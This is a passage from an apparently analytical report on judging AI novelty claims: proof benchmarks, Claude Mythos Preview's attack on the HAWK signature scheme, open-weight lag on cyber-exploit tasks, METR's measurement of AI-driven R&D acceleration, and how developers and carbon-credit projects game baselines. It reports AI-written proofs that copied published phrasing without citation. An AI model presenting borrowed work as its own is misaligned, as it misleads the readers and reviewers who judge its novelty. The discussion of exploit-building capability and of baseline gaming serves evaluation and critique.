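The first round produced no clear score, because anyone could enter and the organisers neither graded the proofs formally nor verified that the AI had worked alone. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes attempts by an internal model, with people choosing among some of them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran every test themselves and admitted only systems built on public models. About 30 experts graded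 the proofs without knowing which system had written them. First Proof (2026) reported the third round in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Problems solved by at least one system | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold | 7, for $3,200 | 9, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's public model alone | 5, for $117 | 7, for $36 |
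| Scaffold using the open-weight Kimi K3 | not tested | 0, for about $2,000 |

Each round used new problems, so the improvement partly depends on whether October's problems were harder or easier. The comparison within October is more reliable because every system had the same ten problems and 24 hours. It suggests that, for this kind of work, a baseline of open-weight models would have been far lower than one of paid public models.

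A system can borrow from published work even when the answer to a problem is unpublished. One June problem resembled another that its author had already solved in a published paper. Three systems solved it by adapting that proof, and several solutions copied the author's phrasing, in places line by line, without citing the paper. In October, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

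June's screening also makes older models look worse than they were. None of the models used to screen the problems had solved any of the final ten, but the organisers had dropped two candidates after a model found published work that gave the answer directly or made it easy to derive. If those two had stayed in, the older models might have scored two out of twelve instead of zero.

An easier design uses problems that people solved after a model's training ended. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) collects open problems but also includes 110 recently solved ones to test whether models can rediscover the solutions. A recent solution date doesn't rule out an earlier published answer, though, and the collection's reviewers removed one problem for that reason.

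First Proof and the rediscovery test measure capability without producing discoveries, since every problem in them already has a solution. They also do not test how well a system chooses questions, which is a large part of research.

### When part of the answer was known

Google's AI co-scientist, a system of Gemini agents that proposes hypotheses, seemed to pass a similar test in February 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found, but not yet published, that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by taking tails from different viruses. Given the question of how these pieces spread, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

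*New Scientist* reported the following month that the system's input had included the group's 2023 paper, which already described the DNA taking viral tails. The researchers had assumed then that the tails came only from viruses in the same cell, so the paper lacked the idea that the DNA could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés replied that all the pieces were public but scattered, and that the system had put them together. He added that other AI systems his team tried had not found the answer. Another critic said that the drugs the co-scientist had proposed for liver scarring were already well known to counteract it.

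Both sides can be right about the bacteria, because the input already contained the idea that the DNA takes viral tails, but the idea that it takes them from outside the same cell was new to the published record. The developer should claim only that second idea, and the baseline for the claim is what other people or models would conclude from the same input. The failures of the other AI systems are the best evidence that the co-scientist added something, but that evidence would be stronger if the prompts and the number of attempts were reported. Comparing the system's two days with the group's years of work is misleading, because the group also had to show by experiment that the idea was true.

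### Two years of attempts on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication.

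The review of HAWK is a stronger human baseline than 80 years of work on the unit distance problem, because the reviewers were specialists who were looking for attacks like the one the model found and had good reason to publish them. The designers' quick withdrawal is good evidence that the attack was correct and new to the people who knew HAWK best.

The two-year figure still doesn't show how much effort reviewers put into HAWK. They had other candidates to study, and perhaps nobody had spent 60 uninterrupted hours on the part of HAWK that turned out to be weak. A better record of the baseline would include the number of reviewers, their hours and the lines of attack they had tried.

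### A new result or a new capability

A result that passes all four checks may still not require a new capability, because a public model given the same effort might have found it too. Testers can check this by rerunning the task with a public model. For HAWK, they would give the model a $100,000 budget and an equally skilled researcher who hadn't seen the attack. They would use a version trained before July and block its internet access.

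A success would show that the attack was new but the ability to find it was already public. A single failure would be much less informative, because it could be bad luck.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports an experiment close to this on the unit distance problem. A scaffold ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and, after 15 rounds of exploration, produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. First Proof's problem authors were already using Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, so unless Google later retrained it, the model can't have learned the May proof from its training data. This is substantial evidence that much of the ability was already public, although a draft with the right structure is not a verified proof.

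A rerun can also give away part of the answer. Choosing a problem that someone has just solved reveals that it is solvable, and asking for a counterexample reveals that the statement is false. The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they prompted it as if the problem were easier.

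Developers often find their successes by running a model on a long list of problems, and testing another model on only those successes is unfair to it. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. If a public model had the same 2.5% chance of solving each problem, it would also solve about nine of the 353, but it would have only about a 21% chance of solving at least one of the nine the agent solved. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the overlap would probably be larger, but a fair rerun still has to cover all 353.

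## Measuring lead time and changes in the pace of progress

A rerun with public models shows whether a capability is new on one date. Lead time is the time between when a capability first appears and when a public or open-weight model has it, so it measures how long a claim of novelty stays true.

### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a company's staff start using a model on 1 March, selected partners on 1 May and the public on 1 June, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 September. The lead time over open-weight models is then six, four or three months, depending on the starting date. The partners' date is suited to measuring how long defenders have to prepare, and the staff's date to measuring how far ahead the company is. Outsiders rarely know the staff's date, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR obtained it for Anthropic's models, including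 unreleased ones.

The date a lead ends depends on the task and on what counts as a match. On UK AISI's simulated network attack, Mythos Preview led public models by only sixteen days, if completing the attack at all counts as a match. On Anthropic's Firefox test, the public model Opus 5 still had not matched Mythos Preview in July.

Open-weight models took longer. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates GLM-5.3 to August, four to five months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's tests support the same conclusion. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each. Neither result shows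 that GLM-5.3 succeeds as often as Mythos Preview. Requiring an equal success rate would be a stricter standard and might give a later date.

If no open-weight model has matched a capability yet, we know only its minimum lead time. Suppose open-weight models matched six of ten capabilities after an average of four months and have not matched the other four after eight months. The average for the six is four months, but the average for all ten is at least 5.6 months.

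### How far behind open-weight models are

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) paired open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated network attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025.

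AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But "four to seven months" applies only to the better of the two open-weight models. The other, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on the network attack than a model seven months older that had not been among the leaders.

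In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index instead. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

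| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, July | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber index, October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General index, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Part of the difference comes from the subject tested. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind on a general index, a shorter lag than either of its cyber lags. Other general measures give similar figures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of 4.4 months.

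Public benchmarks may also understate how far open-weight models lag behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. One plausible reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they can see.

The estimates also use different end dates. AISI measured the lag at the open-weight model's release, but the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. If such models come out every three months and are each two months behind at release, the lag varies between two and five months and averages 3.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count Epoch AI's six to seven months back from October. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August would give about four to five months, which is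 close to AISI's result for short tasks.

Raschka excludes restricted models, so his three-month figure understates how far open-weight models trail the most capable systems in existence. It shows roughly how long ordinary customers could use a capability before anyone could download a model that had it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Claims that progress has sped up use a different kind of baseline, the earlier trend extended forward. Researchers treat this extension as what would have happened without AI assistance, because nobody can rerun last year without it.

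METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to measure a change in the pace of progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's benchmark results and its computing and staffing data, and interviewing about fifteen employees, to determine how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

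Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index places models and benchmarks on a common scale using item response theory. Epoch AI gives a typical formula for this method:

**P(correct answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, raising a model's ability from one point below the difficulty to one point above lifts its success rate from 27% to 73%. Raising it from three points above to five lifts the success rate only from 95% to 99%. When models get nearly everything right, a few faulty questions can therefore greatly change the measured pace. METR warned that this was increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks.

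Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the reference period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval is misleadingly narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

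METR then had to separate AI's contribution to the speed-up from other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. The 80% is a judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Staffing is harder to rule out than training compute, because one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

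Staff also estimated in informal polls that AI made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could fit with only a doubling of the pace of progress. Better models come from more training compute and from better software. If software supplied half of earlier progress and the growth of training compute has not changed, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If this computing power matters as much as their labour and stays the same, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. The calculation makes the poll estimates plausible, but it depends heavily on the assumed shares.

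*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes METR's 80% figure. Even if training compute is ruled out, more computing power for experiments could explain part of the acceleration, and Anthropic had good reason to expand it once AI let researchers test more ideas. Using a model that weights labour at 55% and experimental compute at 45%, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half. As a rough check, if labour and experimental compute grew in proportion, labour would account for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

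The two estimates may be based on different counterfactuals. Tadepalli's lower share seems right for a scenario in which Anthropic loses its AI assistants but keeps the extra experimental compute. If Anthropic would never have bought that compute without AI, some of the compute's effect is also due to AI.

### Google DeepMind's report

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

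The two findings are compatible because they concern different companies and indices, but they show that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of acceleration. Outside scores can't show whether Google is right about its own pace. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February, but a company can catch up through AI assistance, more compute or ideas that others had first. Google also assessed itself, and its account has since become less clear. The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

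Both statements could be true because a trend can stay steady even when AI contributes to progress. Suppose an index rose by 16 points last year and would have risen by only 12 this year without AI, because the easy ideas had run out. If AI assistance brings the gain back to 16, progress will match the extrapolated trend and show no acceleration, although AI added four points. The same problem would make METR's method understate AI's effect at Anthropic.

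### How the choice of trend changes the answer

Consider an invented capability index:

| Jan 2024 | Jul 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 114 | 118 | 130 | 142 |

The index rose by 24 points in the latest year. How much of an acceleration that is depends on the reference period:

| Reference period | Points per year | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
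| January 2024 to July 2025 | 12 | 2.0 times |
| July 2024 to July 2025 | 8 | 3.0 times |
| January to July 2024 | 20 | 1.2 times |

A slow stretch in the reference period makes later progress look faster. METR's reference period was about nineteen months long, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic had such a stretch before late 2025. Other writers used different reference periods. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as working twice as fast as "a year ago", and Cotra compared the latest year with the twelve months before it.

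The choice matters for Anthropic's own policy. Cotra explains that one of its thresholds applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest *sustained* rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. That baseline is more demanding than an average that includes a slow stretch. In August, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below a factor of two, but METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its amended S-1 filing of 10 November 2026, a document for investors, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on expected rather than observed progress. Estimates ranged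 from 1.1 to 2.9, so measurement alone could hardly have settled whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two.

The choice of index can matter as much as the dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four indices in April. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, but a straight line was the best fit for the fourth. That index gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The other three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily. A single data set can also give two impressions. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the trend in the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time looks like stagnation, then a burst, then a return to the earlier slope.

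Combined data from several companies can show an acceleration that didn't occur at any of them. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of their combined revenue rose as Anthropic's share of it increased.

Epoch AI also fitted eight curve shapes to the earlier part of each series and compared their predictions with scores from the next six months. On the three accelerating indices, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and other models. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as that of the other models. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

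A one-time jump and a lasting increase in the pace of progress look the same at first. If an index normally rises by 12 points a year and one new method adds another 12, progress will seem to double that year, then return to normal the next. METR found a lasting change more plausible after it included newer, unreleased models. Epoch AI's result also complicates METR's comparison, because the first reasoning models arrived in 2024, partway through METR's reference period.

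### Forecasts and expiry dates

Measured lags help forecast when a restricted capability will become available to everyone. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. For a cyber capability like those it tested, defenders should plan for the short end of the range, about four months, because being ready too early does less harm than being ready too late. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

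Forecasting changes in the lag is riskier. Dborin, in *Prediction*, studied the gap and forecast that a frontier open-source model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures could lead to a similar mistake. By those figures, the length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would close the 4.4-month lag in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag on its general index has risen from three months to four, even as the lag AISI measures on cyber tasks has narrowed.

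A faster frontier could shorten or lengthen the lag. Suppose open-weight models are eight index points behind and the frontier gains 24 points a year, so the lag is four months. If everyone's pace doubles, the same eight points take two months to cover. If only the leading company's pace doubles, after six months the gap will have grown to 20 points and the lag to five months.

These uncertainties are a reason to give novelty claims short expiry dates and to rerun the comparisons behind them. A company that announces on 1 December that no open-weight model can do a certain cyber task should rerun the comparison by 1 April, because four months is the short end of AISI's range. If it doesn't, the claim should lapse. A claim to lead all *public* models may expire much sooner, because a rival's next release can end the lead.

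A claim's expiry is not evidence that other models have caught up, so a company can't use it to justify relaxing its safeguards.

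## How baselines are gamed

Gaming a baseline means choosing or influencing it so that a claim looks better, which doesn't require false data. The people who profit from a claim often get to choose its baseline. Carbon markets provide the best evidence of what happens when they do, because researchers have compared old projects' baselines with what happened at similar sites. Some of the worst over-crediting there came from developers who followed the rules.

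*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects and about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real emission cuts.

| Project type | What the credits pay for | Credits that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | Replacing electricity from fossil fuels | No significant cut found |
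| Forest management in the United States | Logging less | No significant cut found |
| Cookstoves | Burning less wood | 11% |
| SF6 | Destroying an industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | Protecting threatened forest | 25% |
| HFC-23 | Destroying another waste gas | 68% |

The last column is the offset achievement ratio:

**Ratio = A × I ÷ C**

A project can receive too many carbon credits by claiming a larger emission cut than a credible baseline supports, or by claiming a cut that would have happened without the credits. These errors multiply, so moderate ones soon become large. If half the projects would have gone ahead anyway and the other half claim twice their real cut, only a quarter of the credits are real.

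The 16% is a rough figure. Probst and colleagues counted statistically insignificant results as zero, which could hide small real cuts. But they left out some problems, such as protected forests that later burn down, and they consider their count of worthless credits a minimum.

*Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that the most widely used offset programmes often overestimate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. It relies partly on Probst's figures, so it is not fully independent confirmation. It also quotes a former developer's complaint that rule-writers forget the "1,000 smart people next door that will try to game them".

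### Making waste in order to destroy it

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The crediting rules counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008.

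The baseline was the waste gas a factory would have released without credits, and the factory controlled how much of that gas it made. The CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, written by technical advisers to the Clean Development Mechanism, describes the limit on how much waste gas could earn credits. The limit was 3% of the factory's refrigerant output, or the factory's lowest yearly rate from 2000 to 2004 if that was lower. Best practice was 1.4%. A plant with a 3% limit that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year could earn about 3.5 million credits by producing waste gas at the limit, which is 1.9 million more than the 1.6 million it could earn at best practice.

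Carbon Market Watch's *AM0001 Revision request* (2010) points out that most plants operated just above their limits, and that two plants had much lower waste rates when they couldn't claim credits. Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) likewise found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they earned nothing for destroying it. Waste rates also vary with a plant's workload and the age of its catalyst, but this ordinary variation would not match the periods when plants could claim credits.

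Russian factories also produced more waste gas when they could earn carbon credits under another Kyoto programme. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, one plant's waste SF6 rose from 2% of its useful SF6 output to 16.9% once it was eligible. The plants received an estimated 28 to 33 million extra credits. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, explains that Russia approved the projects without international oversight, and that three of the four lost their safeguards while the fourth never had any.

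Yet HFC-23 projects have the highest share of real credits in the table, because factories had no commercial reason to destroy the gas unless they earned credits for it. Carbon Pulse describes a study of 12 projects in China and Mexico in which uncredited emission cuts nearly balanced the excess credits. Proof that people gamed a baseline therefore doesn't show how large the net error was.

An AI developer that runs a rival's model for comparison controls its own baseline. It can make almost any rival look weak by allowing one attempt, a short prompt and no tools. In Semgrep's tests, the same OpenAI model found 6.5 times as large a share of flaws with the best of three scaffolds as with the worst.

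Weak baselines are common in machine-learning research. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning beat standard numerical methods at solving equations such as those for fluid flow. Sixty of the papers (79%) used a weak baseline, for example by comparing a fast, rough answer with a slow, precise one. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 recent recommendation algorithms and succeeded with seven. Comparatively simple methods could often beat six of those seven.

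Neither review shows that the researchers meant to mislead. Researchers know their own method best and spend more time improving it, which is enough to produce a weak baseline. A baseline is suspect if the rival model scores lower in the developer's test than in independent tests under similar conditions. It is also suspect if the report details how the developer tuned the new model but gives no such detail for the old one.

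A company could also lower the baseline by tightening the filters on its older public model just before a comparison. No company is known to have done this, but the HFC-23 case suggests it is possible. Such a change would be easy to miss, as outside testers found when Claude Fable 5 passed some of their questions to an older model.

### Paying for wind farms that were already worth building

The investment test for carbon credits should reject a wind farm that would make enough money without them. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) checked the test's decisions in India without estimating any farm's profits. They looked for farms that developers had built without credits even though those farms were worse than ones the test had approved.

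In 2011, for instance, a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with credits at Jangi, in Gujarat. That same year, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without them. The smaller farm had less wind and was three miles farther from the nearest electrical substation. If the smaller farm was worth building without credits, the larger one almost certainly was too.

Of 476 Indian wind farms with credits, 257 were better on all three counts than at least one farm built without credits in the same state and year. These 257 farms accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. That is a minimum, because the method identifies only the obvious cases. Calel and colleagues calculate that a lottery would have given such farms fewer credits than the regulators did. One reason is that India's authorities favoured large, well-placed farms, which were the most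 likely to be profitable without credits.

The small farms may have had advantages that don't appear in the data, such as cheap land. But Calel and colleagues found that a hidden factor would have to match the approval decisions almost perfectly to overturn the result.

If most applicants don't need the credits, even a fairly accurate test approves many projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Suppose 100 developers apply and only 20 of their projects are additional, meaning they would not happen without the credits. A test that passes 90% of those 20 and 30% of the other 80 approves 18 additional projects and 24 others, so only 43% of the approved projects are additional.

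| Applicants | Wrongly passed | Genuine approvals | Wrong approvals | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 additional, 80 not | 30% | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| 20 additional, 180 not | 30% | 18 | 54 | 25% |
| 20 additional, 80 not | 2.5% | 18 | 2 | 90% |

In the second row, easy approval has attracted another 100 developers who don't need the credits. The test is as accurate as before, but three quarters of its approvals are now wrong. The third row shows how strict the test would have to be for 90% of approvals to be correct.

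If 20 of 100 announced advances are real, a review that passes 90% of the real ones and 30% of the rest will pass 18 real advances and 24 that aren't. An outdated comparison model makes the review too easy to pass, because a capability will count as new if last year's public models lacked it, even if current ones have it.

A comparison model can be out of date without any attempt to mislead, as Opus 4.6 was in METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5. METR named both models, so readers could see the gap between them. They could not have seen it in an announcement that compared Fable 5 only with "previous models". Warning signs are a comparison model listed without a version and date, or one that its developer had already replaced.

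The method used on the Indian wind farms also suggests a quick test for AI claims. A sceptic can refute a claim by finding one older or cheaper public model that did the same task with no more help and no larger budget. The sceptic doesn't have to work out the most that public models could have achieved. Failing to find such a model proves much less, since perhaps nobody has tried one on the task.

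### Choosing a reference area under greater threat

A forest project earns credits for trees that people would otherwise have cut down. Early projects estimated that loss by choosing a reference area, measuring how fast it had lost forest and projecting that rate forward. If the reference area was easier for loggers and farmers to reach than the project's own forest, the estimate was too high.

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, describe a project in Peru whose reference area lay immediately outside its boundary. Travel took an average of 25.5 hours to the project and 13.8 hours to the reference area. Forest covered 95% of the project when it began and 78% of the reference area at the start of its measurement period. Across 17 projects with published maps, reference areas were generally easier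 to reach and less forested. Their median rate of forest loss was 0.69% a year, compared with 0.41% in better-matched control areas, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Besides choosing the reference area, developers could choose among several approved methods for forecasting the loss. Swinfield and colleagues roughly estimate that the reference areas explained 57% of the over-crediting in those 17 projects and the forecasts about 78%. The shares add up to more than 100% because differences in satellite measurements reduced the over-crediting. With so few projects, the split is very uncertain.

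Researchers and the carbon industry have argued bitterly over these findings. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), by West and colleagues, started much of the dispute. It compared projects in six countries with weighted combinations of similar sites outside the projects, and concluded that most projects had produced no carbon benefit. A rebuttal, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), objected that the comparison sites failed common tests of suitability in 24 of 30 cases. It also objected that West's team drew general conclusions from 24 projects it had not chosen at random.

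Verra's *Response to new West et al study in Science magazine* (2023) made the same complaint about the sample, noting that its registry contained 93 such projects. Verra had a financial interest in the outcome because registries earn fees on the credits they issue. Other critics argued that the global satellite maps academics use miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect.

Later work answered some of these objections. Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations covering 44 projects, or 45% of those producing credits by 2020. In the project areas, the global map they tested showed a median of 0.26% deforestation a year, compared with 0.17% on the projects' own maps. The projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 26.5. Nine large projects caused much of this excess, and without them the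 factor was about four. Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* reports a similar conclusion from another study in *Science*.

The critics were right that estimates for individual projects are unreliable. Probst and colleagues compared two assessments of the same 26 projects, one by West's team and one by a team led by Guizar-Coutiño. One team found that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other found 18.5%, and their estimates for individual projects were only moderately correlated (0.4). West's harshest conclusion also looks too strong, because 36 of the 44 projects in the larger study did slow deforestation. West co-authored both syntheses, so they are not entirely independent of his earlier work. Still, the evidence for large over-crediting is now much better than the evidence against it.

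An AI developer can game a baseline by comparing its system with people unlike those who would normally do the task. Microsoft's medical system was more than four times as accurate as generalist doctors who were barred from using references, but only 2.3 times as accurate as the doctors in a later study who could use them. The difference shows how much the comparison group matters, though it isn't evidence of bad faith, because Microsoft had disclosed the ban.

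A more blatant version would be to recruit people with a few weeks' training and call them experts. Readers can check for this, as researchers did with the forests, by comparing the group's qualifications, tools and working time with those of people who do the job. They can do this without knowing what the right group would have scored.

Even a well-chosen reference area becomes outdated. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (2026), by a co-author of the study of 44 projects, gives the example of a project that registered in 2012 with a baseline from the previous decade. Fire caused 42% of the world's tree-cover loss in 2025, more than double its share twenty years earlier, and any forecast based on the earlier pattern would have missed this increase. A human baseline measured before specialists had AI tools becomes outdated in the same way.

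### Averages that attract the wrong applicants

California set regional averages as forest baselines to stop developers from inventing their own. A landowner whose forest held more carbon than the average could earn credits immediately by promising not to log it down to that level. The rule was the same for everyone, but landowners knew which forests would exceed the average without any change in management.

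Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, show how this worked in the Southern Cascades. The regional average for mixed conifer forest, which combined wet forests near the coast with drier ones inland, was 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre. The wettest part, where projects clustered, averaged 150.5 tonnes. The owner of 10,000 typical acres there could therefore claim credits for about 287,000 tonnes, before deductions, without changing anything.

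Across 65 projects, Badgley and colleagues estimated that 29.4% of the initial credits were excess (90% interval 20.1% to 37.8%), worth about $410 million. They compared each forest with others containing similar trees, but did not test whether its owners would have logged it. The studies behind the first table did test for changes in logging and found no significant effect overall, which is why their estimate is much worse.

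One New Mexico project of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine was placed in a category for sparse woodland whose official average carbon level was zero. It earned 4.4 million credits, and Badgley and colleagues consider all of them excess. In 89% of projects across the programme, the carbon level forecast without credits was within 5% of the regional average, which was the lowest level the rules allowed. It's hard to believe that nearly every owner had independently planned to log almost to that minimum.

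Selection can distort a programme's apparent results. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025) describes Chinese manufacturers that forecast a 20% fall in emissions when they applied for credits, but whose emissions rose by 49% over four years. The researchers attribute about 70% of that rise to which firms applied, since fast-growing firms were more likely to want new equipment. They attribute the rest to firms using more efficient equipment to expand production.

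AI developers know where their model is strong, and they can choose benchmarks that favor it without falsifying any scores. They can also benefit from chance. Suppose a new model is no better than the best public one, and its developer compares them on 20 unrelated benchmarks. If each benchmark has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an advance, the chance of at least one false advance is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

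If a model that is no better than its predecessor has a 5% chance of appearing to win on each of 20 independent benchmarks, it will appear to win on three or more about 8% of the time. Three wins out of 20 are therefore some evidence of progress, but a reader who sees only the wins can't tell how likely they were to occur by chance. Real benchmarks overlap, so 20 of them provide fewer than 20 independent chances of a false win, but a developer can add more by trying different prompts, budgets and scoring rules.

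*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented a case of selection among models, reporting that Meta had tested 27 private variants on a popular chatbot leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard let some companies withhold scores they didn't want to publish. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through random error with a standard deviation of five points, the best score will be about ten points too high on average. Meta's variants may have differed in quality, so this calculation shows how large the bias can be but doesn't estimate how much Meta gained.

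The most useful sign of gaming is a missing result. If a company reported its scores on a benchmark for three models in a row but not for the fourth, readers should ask for the missing score. The omission can be innocent, for example if every model now gets nearly full marks on that benchmark. An advance that appears on one cybersecurity benchmark but not on any closely related ones is also suspicious.

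### Default values that all lean the same way

Efficient cookstoves burn less wood, and projects that give them away earn carbon credits for the savings. Measuring every household's wood use is expensive, so most methods rely on surveys, laboratory ratings and standard values. Project developers have some choice over these values, including the share of wood that doesn't grow back.

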